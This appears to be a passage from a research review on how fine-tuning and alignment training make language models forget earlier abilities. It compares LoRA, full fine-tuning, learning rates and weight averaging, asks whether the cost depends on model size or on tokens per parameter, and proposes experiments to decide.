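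Shuttleworth and colleagues used LoRA to train RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, and it fell most at low ranks. They attribute this to new components accumulating in the weights across tasks. A post-training pipeline that merges a new adapter after every stage might have the same problem.

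*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) seems to contradict this. When BERT, a similar older model, learned several tasks in a row, average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA models had learned the tasks less well in the first place, so they had less accuracy to lose, and their final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%.

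LoRA does not prevent forgetting in a single round of training either. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained with ordinary LoRA still lost substantial old ability. A penalty on changes that matter for the old data, based on an estimate of the loss's curvature, recovered about 4 percentage points, but strengthening the penalty slowed or reduced learning.

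### LoRA or a lower learning rate

Most of these comparisons use one learning rate per method, usually the one that gives the best score on the new task. This can be misleading because, as Joshi and colleagues found, runs that learn the new task about equally well can forget very different amounts. If the chosen rate is too high for one method, the other will seem to protect old abilities better.

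*Optimizer-Model Consistency* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2-small and Llama-2-7B, using many learning rates for each method and checkpoints from throughout training. On GPT-2-small, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. LoRA with larger ranks came closer to full fine-tuning but did not overtake it. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama-2-7B.

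When each method uses only its best learning rate for the new task, the same experiments reproduce Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also learns less and forgets less, and it gives a better trade-off than LoRA. On this evidence, a developer could get most of LoRA's protection against forgetting by lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning.

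The case at 7 billion parameters is weaker than it looks, however, because the Llama-2-7B comparison used only mathematics data. Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning preferable on mathematics, and their result in LoRA's favour was on code. Comparing the two methods on code at that size, across a full range of learning rates, would be a better test.

Evidence from image models is more favorable to LoRA. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and measured how much of its accuracy on other pictures it kept. On satellite photographs, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41.2% of the old accuracy, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Lowering the learning rate helped full fine-tuning, but even the lowest of the four rates tested preserved only 55%. A still lower rate might have closed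 the gap. On traffic signs, however, LoRA learned the new task less well than full fine-tuning did.

A comparison of LoRA with other methods also suggests that the learning rate affects forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six methods that train few parameters, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, which then forgot the most.

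*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tried the small fixed learning rate recommended in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* and found that it severely reduced performance on the new task. Its method instead takes small steps on batches with high loss, which carry the most risk of forgetting, and larger steps as the loss falls. Marek and colleagues used replay, which let their small models train at a high rate, and so in fewer steps, without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

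For language models, LoRA therefore does not reliably reduce forgetting more than full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate when both learn the new task equally well. LoRA is still useful because it needs less memory and lets a developer recover the original model by removing the adapter. After full fine-tuning, recovering the original model is only possible if someone has kept a copy.

### Averaging or a lower learning rate

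The evidence for weight averaging is more favourable but less direct. Lin and colleagues found that it worked better than early stopping, which also keeps the weights closer to their starting values, so averaging does more than undo the last part of training. But they did not compare it with a lower learning rate, which could be a stronger baseline than early stopping.

Much of the harm that Rofin and colleagues saw at high learning rates seemed to come from the first training steps. If a high rate moves the weights in directions that the new task does not need, averaging removes only part of that movement, while a low rate might avoid most of it. But a low rate does not reduce the trade-off that remains when both tasks need the same weights. The two methods can be combined by fine-tuning at a modest rate and then averaging the result with the starting model.

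Averaging takes less compute to tune than the learning rate, because a developer can test many averaging ratios after one fine-tuning run instead of starting a new run for each setting. A developer who has already aligned a model can test averaging in an afternoon.

### Small and overtrained models

If the quadratic formula were exact, averaging would remove the same share of forgetting from every model, but a larger absolute amount from a sharper one. In the quadratic example, doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting that averaging halfway removes, from 0.30 to 0.60. Overtrained models should therefore gain more from averaging in absolute terms, because they forget more.

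The gain may be smaller in practice, because Watts and colleagues found that the formula overestimates forgetting most in the longest-trained models. If these models' loss rose linearly rather than quadratically with the size of the weight change, halving the change would remove half of the forgetting, not three-quarters. A model that has lost plasticity may also need a larger weight change to learn anything, and could then lose more of its new skill when the weights are averaged.

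For LoRA, even the direction of the effect is unclear. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, its best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and high rates produce intruder dimensions. High fine-tuning rates also damage overtrained models most. LoRA might therefore suit these models badly unless the developer chooses a rate below the best one for the new task. This is only a guess, because a learning rate for A and B does not translate directly into a step size for W.

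It is also unclear how model size affects these results. Biderman and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning changes with size. Lin and colleagues tested averaging at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but with different base models and alignment methods, so their results do not isolate the effect of size. Neither group varied the length of pre-training. Much of the evidence on LoRA comes from Llama-2-7B, which was trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than today's small models.

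A direct test would start with models of one size trained on different numbers of tokens. Researchers would fine-tune each one fully and with LoRA at many learning rates, average the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of its starting model, and compare forgetting at equal loss on the new task. Repeating this at a second size, with the same numbers of tokens per parameter, would show whether small models benefit more for reasons other than overtraining.

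## Whether the alignment tax follows size, tokens per parameter or saturation

The alignment tax is usually larger for small models than for large ones from the same family. The cause could be their size, their higher number of training tokens per parameter, or being closer to the limit of the knowledge they can store. Separating these explanations requires experiments that change one factor at a time, and few such experiments use alignment data.

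### Small and large models in the same family

The idea that alignment reduces small models' abilities most comes largely from two early papers by Anthropic researchers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* summarises their results. Askell and colleagues (2021) used a prompt to make models behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, and large models lost little ability. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the drop in performance did not depend on model size. Forgetting cannot explain any of this tax, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

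Bai and colleagues (2022) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost ability, while those with 13 and 52 billion improved on tests without worked examples.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found a similar pattern in story writing. Sui gave each model the beginning of a published story, then compared the model's average loss on the author's next sentence with its average loss on a sentence it wrote itself. For base models of every size, the loss on the author's sentence was a little over twice the loss on the model's own. Instruction tuning usually raised this ratio, and Sui treats the increase as an alignment tax on creative writing. The table gives the results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

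| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | +38% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | +13% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | +8% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | +50% |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | +39% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | +76% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | +53% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | +55% |
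| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2.17 | 2.13 | −2% |
| Mistral-Small, 24 billion | 2.12 | 2.07 | −2% |

Sui describes the tax as shrinking steadily with size in OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3, but in Gemma-3 it did not shrink between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had no tax, while much larger models had a large one, so the post-training recipe seems to matter at least as much as size.

The measure is also questionable because each model scored its own writing. When Sui had a separate model score the stories of four instruction-tuned models, their ratios fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.02–1.16. Much of the apparent tax may therefore reflect tuned models' greater confidence in their own text rather than duller stories. Sui did not rescore any base models this way, so the trend with size still depends on the less reliable self-scores.

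*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* includes a pilot study, with a preregistered analysis, that measured how much training a correction takes rather than how much ability the model loses. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until they met fixed targets. A correction counted only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

According to the fitted exponents, a model ten times larger needed about 91% fewer examples to stop choosing common misconceptions, and about 70% fewer to stop giving risky answers about matters such as seeking power. It needed an estimated 22% fewer to stop agreeing with whatever view a user states, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. The result for misconceptions was much weaker when the target depended on each model's starting error, so it partly reflects the larger models' head start. Needing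 fewer examples should mean less forgetting, but the pilot did not test this.

### Why these families cannot settle the question

In OLMo-2, size and tokens per parameter are closely linked. The 1-billion-parameter model saw 4 trillion tokens, or about 4,000 per parameter, and the 32-billion-parameter model saw about 6 trillion, or about 190 per parameter. The tax should be 5.7 times smaller in the larger model if it is proportional to 1/√N, and 4.6 times smaller if it is proportional to √(D/N). Measurements of the tax are far too imprecise to distinguish the two.

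The pilot study has the same problem. It repeated two of the corrections on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which were reportedly all trained on the same number of tokens.

Gemma-3 is a partial exception. Google reports training the 4-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens and the 12-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion, so both saw about 1,000 tokens per parameter. Sui's measure of the tax still fell from 76% to 53% between them, which suggests that size matters by itself. But the 27-billion-parameter model saw only about 520 tokens per parameter, and its tax was as high as the 12-billion-parameter model's, which neither size nor the ratio would predict. With only three models and a doubtful measure, this is weak evidence at best.

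It helps to write the damage as proportional to D^a/N^b, the form that Kumar and colleagues used for rounding. Each kind of comparison then reveals something different about the exponents:

- Models of one size, trained on different numbers of tokens, reveal a.
- Models of different sizes, trained on the same number of tokens, reveal b.
- Models of different sizes, trained at the same ratio, reveal b − a, because D then grows in step with N.

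If the alignment tax depends only on size, a is zero, and if it depends only on tokens per parameter, a equals b. Most families of released models allow a rough estimate of b but provide almost no information about a.

### Forgetting laws

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) proposed an early law for forgetting and avoided the problem by using a single model. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. Forgetting rose as a power law in the number of trained parameters and in the number of steps. Because the model never changed, the law does not show how forgetting varies with model size. Kalajdzievski pointed out that released models of different sizes often also differ in training data and setup, which can matter more than the parameter count.

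The same paper cites a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more than smaller ones. The result may depend on how they measured forgetting, since larger models usually start with higher scores and so have more points to lose.

Test scores can also understate how much a model has changed. After Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 on general instructions, its accuracy on hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave a different answer to about a third of them. Two models with the same alignment tax in points may therefore have changed by very different amounts.

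Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, came much closer to isolating size. They pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, all on about 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text, including code, emails and legal documents, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Forgetting was the rise in pre-training loss by the time the model did best on held-out text of the new kind. It followed this law:

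forgetting = k × F^β / N^α + E

F is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, and k, α, β and E are constants fitted to each kind of text. The size exponent α ranged from 0.32 for general web text to 0.81 for old books. Making the model ten times larger therefore divides the first term by 2 to 6.5.

For 30 million tokens of code, the fitted law gives a rise in loss of 0.62 for the smallest model and 0.12 for the largest. Perplexity on the original text would rise by 85% in the smallest model and 13% in the largest.

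The constant E was about 0.05 for nearly every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning at a constant learning rate higher than the final pre-training rate, which they say undid some of the benefit of the earlier decay. This part of the damage would remain even in a very large model.

Since all the models had about the same ratio, α estimates b − a. It was above zero for all 12 kinds of text, so tokens per parameter cannot be the only factor in fine-tuning. For rounding, the exponents from Kumar and colleagues make b − a slightly negative. A larger model may have more ways to fit new text without disturbing what it has already learned, whereas rounding changes nearly every weight in a model of any size.

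The models were not perfectly matched. The token counts that Bethune and colleagues list give about 124 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 79 for the largest, which slightly favours the largest. A more serious mismatch is that the two largest models had a lower peak learning rate in pre-training (3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³). Because the fine-tuning rate was always a thirtieth of that peak, they were also fine-tuned at a lower rate, which by itself reduces forgetting. Their lower pre-training peak, however, would tend to increase forgetting.

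As a check, they fitted the law using only the three smaller models, which all had the same peak rate, and predicted the pre-training loss of the two larger ones after fine-tuning. The average error was 0.83%, or about 0.025 on a loss of 3, which is small compared with the difference between 0.62 and 0.12. The effect of size is therefore probably real, though its exponent is uncertain.

### Replay and the role of capacity

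Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models forget more because they have to divide their capacity between old and new text. The small models they tested lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pre-training.

Yet mixing a little pre-training data into the fine-tuning data prevented most of this. When the mix contained 1% pre-training data, the first term of the law for code shrank by a factor of about 5.5. Without the mixing, a model would have to be 16 times larger to get the same benefit. The mixing had little effect on how well the models learned the new text.

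A model with no spare capacity should not be able to do this. Small models seem to forget mostly because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent it. But these models had seen only about 100 tokens per parameter, so they may have had spare capacity that a model trained on 10,000 per parameter would lack. Consistent with this, Marek and colleagues found that replay protected their 6-million-parameter models less well after much longer pre-training.

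### Size and training length in controlled runs

Watts and colleagues matched models of different sizes at 800 tokens per parameter, but the models' peak learning rates differed tenfold, so this comparison cannot confirm the effect of size. Two other sets of their runs would allow cleaner comparisons. At 200 tokens per parameter, the 60- and 150-million-parameter models both had a peak rate of 10⁻³, so any difference in forgetting between them would come mainly from size. The 20-million-parameter models had a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻³ at 200, 400 and 800 tokens per parameter, so the peak rate could not explain any change in forgetting with longer training.

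McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, varied both model size and training length to test whether language models could run on cheap, unreliable chips. They simulated hardware faults by setting random blocks of four values to zero in the model's calculations. They trained models of ten sizes, up to 110 million parameters, on 10, 20, 80 and 320 tokens per parameter. They trained six larger models, up to 930 million parameters, on at most 20 tokens per parameter, so only the ten smaller sizes cover all four ratios.

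The experiments on models trained normally and then exposed to faults varied training length at one size, 50 million parameters. Longer training helped less as faults became more frequent, and at high enough fault rates it made the model worse. This is progressive sensitivity again, under a different kind of damage. Some of the harm came from predictions becoming too spread out, which simple rescaling could fix. The rest was scrambling that rescaling could not fix, and it also got worse with longer training.

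By contrast, models trained with faults from the start lost almost no capacity until faults became more frequent than in training, regardless of how long they had been trained. Long training therefore does not have to make a model fragile if it includes the same kind of damage.

McCourt and colleagues compared each of these hardened models with the smaller normal model that would match its performance on reliable hardware. The smaller model's size, as a share of the hardened model's, first fell as the hardened models grew, then rose again for the largest ones. Because the hardened models had learned to cope with faults, this trend does not show whether ordinary large models tolerate damage better than small ones. The study also did not include any post-training.

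### Predictions and observations

Each explanation of the alignment tax predicts something different when only one factor changes.

| If the tax depends on | Same size, more tokens | Same ratio, larger model | Same size and tokens, different schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | no change | smaller tax | no change |
| Tokens per parameter | larger tax | no change | no change |
| Saturation | larger tax until the model is full | similar or slightly smaller tax | change only if the model stores more or less |

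The predictions for saturation are the least certain, because saturation depends on what the training text contains as well as the number of tokens. A larger model with the same number of tokens per parameter is trained on more text, but much of the extra text probably repeats facts found in the rest. The larger model should therefore end up about as saturated as the smaller one, or slightly less.

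Hardly any of the available results measure the alignment tax itself, so the next table includes other kinds of damage.

| What changed | Kind of damage | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens | Random noise | more damage | Springer and colleagues |
| More tokens | Fine-tuning on code, 60 million parameters | less forgetting at first, then more | Watts and colleagues |
| More tokens | Simulated faults, 50 million parameters | more damage | McCourt and colleagues |
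| More tokens | Rounding, constant rate then decay, 160 million parameters | no clear change | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
| More tokens | SFT on Anthropic-HH, OLMo-1B | slightly lower scores at the last checkpoint | Springer and colleagues |
| Larger model, same ratio | Fine-tuning on 12 kinds of text | less forgetting | Bethune and colleagues |
| Larger model, same ratio | Rounding | slightly more damage | Kumar and colleagues |
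| Shorter decay | Fine-tuning on code, 60 million parameters | less forgetting | Watts and colleagues |
| No decay | SFT on instructions, 1 and 8 billion parameters | slightly higher scores | Yano and colleagues |

Size alone cannot explain why models of the same size become more fragile with longer training. Larger models also forget less at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and the learning rate schedule matters even when that ratio is fixed, so the ratio alone is not enough either. Saturation could explain the first two findings. It could explain the third only if models trained with less learning rate decay store less knowledge. This is possible, since their base loss is often higher, but nobody has measured how many bits they store.

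For fine-tuning, the simplest reading is that both exponents are above zero and b is larger than a, so more tokens do harm, but a larger model can tolerate more of them per parameter. The learning-rate schedule affects a, perhaps enough to bring it close to zero over some range. The onset law for loss of plasticity is too uncertain to help here.

### The shortage of alignment data

Experiments that fine-tune on code or mathematics may overstate how much a model forgets during alignment. Bethune and colleagues found more forgetting when the fine-tuning text was unlike the pre-training text. A set of mathematics problems caused some of the most forgetting, and Wikipedia some of the least. Ordinary chat answers look more like web pages than like code, so the same model might forget less from alignment than from fine-tuning on code.

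Each study that uses alignment data leaves out at least one of the comparisons. Neither Springer and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same number of tokens per parameter. Lin and colleagues did not vary the length of pre-training, and Han and colleagues tested refusal training mainly to study weight decay.

None of these studies measured how full the models were before alignment or how many stored bits they lost. Of the three explanations, saturation therefore has the least direct evidence for or against it.

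### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would vary size and tokens per parameter independently, then give every model the same alignment training. Reasonable sizes to start with would be 250 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Much smaller models would take less compute, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* warns that some are not competent enough for the question to make sense. For instance, a 70-million-parameter base model cannot be meaningfully sycophantic.

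Researchers would train each size at a constant learning rate and branch off at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens per parameter, leaving out the combination that needs the most compute. The learning rate would decay over 25 tokens per parameter in one set of branches and over a tenth of the run, a fraction developers often use, in the other. If longer training harmed only the second set, the longer decay would be the cause. The whole grid would need about a fifth of the compute used to train Llama-3-8B. Repeating the two smaller sizes at a second peak learning rate would add little compute and show how much the choice of peak matters.

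Every model would then get the same SFT and preference training, at many learning rates. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* recommends comparing models only once they reach the same safety target, with a limit on how often they refuse harmless requests. Otherwise, a model that training had barely changed would seem to have no alignment tax. The safety test should also use kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

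The same paper suggests converting the lost ability into training compute to compare sizes fairly. If an aligned model scores as well as its own base model did after 70% of pre-training, the tax is 30% of the pre-training compute. This works less well for heavily overtrained models, which improve so slowly that a tiny drop in score could correspond to half the pre-training compute. Researchers should therefore also report the drop in scores and the rise in pre-training loss.

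Eight combinations of model size and tokens per parameter would be enough to estimate both exponents. If the rise in loss varied by about 25% around the fitted law, the 95% intervals for a and b − a would each be about ±0.2, which is precise enough to detect a size effect like the one Bethune and colleagues found for most kinds of text. A value of a close to zero would suggest that the alignment tax follows size, and a value of b − a close to zero would suggest that it follows tokens per parameter.

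Testing saturation requires changing how much a model stores while keeping everything else the same. A 250-million-parameter model can hold about 500 million bits, enough for the details of about 9 million invented people like those used by Allen-Zhu and Li. Showing it each person 1,000 times would take about 780 billion tokens, leaving the rest of a 1-trillion-token run for ordinary web text. A second model would see the same web text and the same amount of invented text, but describing only 90,000 people, each shown 100,000 times. Both models would have the same size, tokens per parameter and training schedule, but the first would have about 100 times as many invented facts to store.

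If both models lost the same amount in alignment, saturation would be a poor explanation. If the fuller model lost more, adding random noise to both would help show why. If the noise also damaged the fuller model more, that would suggest its information is tightly packed. Equal damage would suggest it lacks room for anything new.

A smaller version could start from existing SmolLM3 checkpoints, taken from the constant-learning-rate phase at 2, 4 and 8 trillion tokens, or about 700 to 2,700 tokens per parameter. Each would get the same short learning-rate decay on the same text before being aligned. Comparing the three would show whether longer pre-training raises the alignment tax in a 3-billion-parameter model. This would take less than 1% of the compute used for Llama-3-8B.
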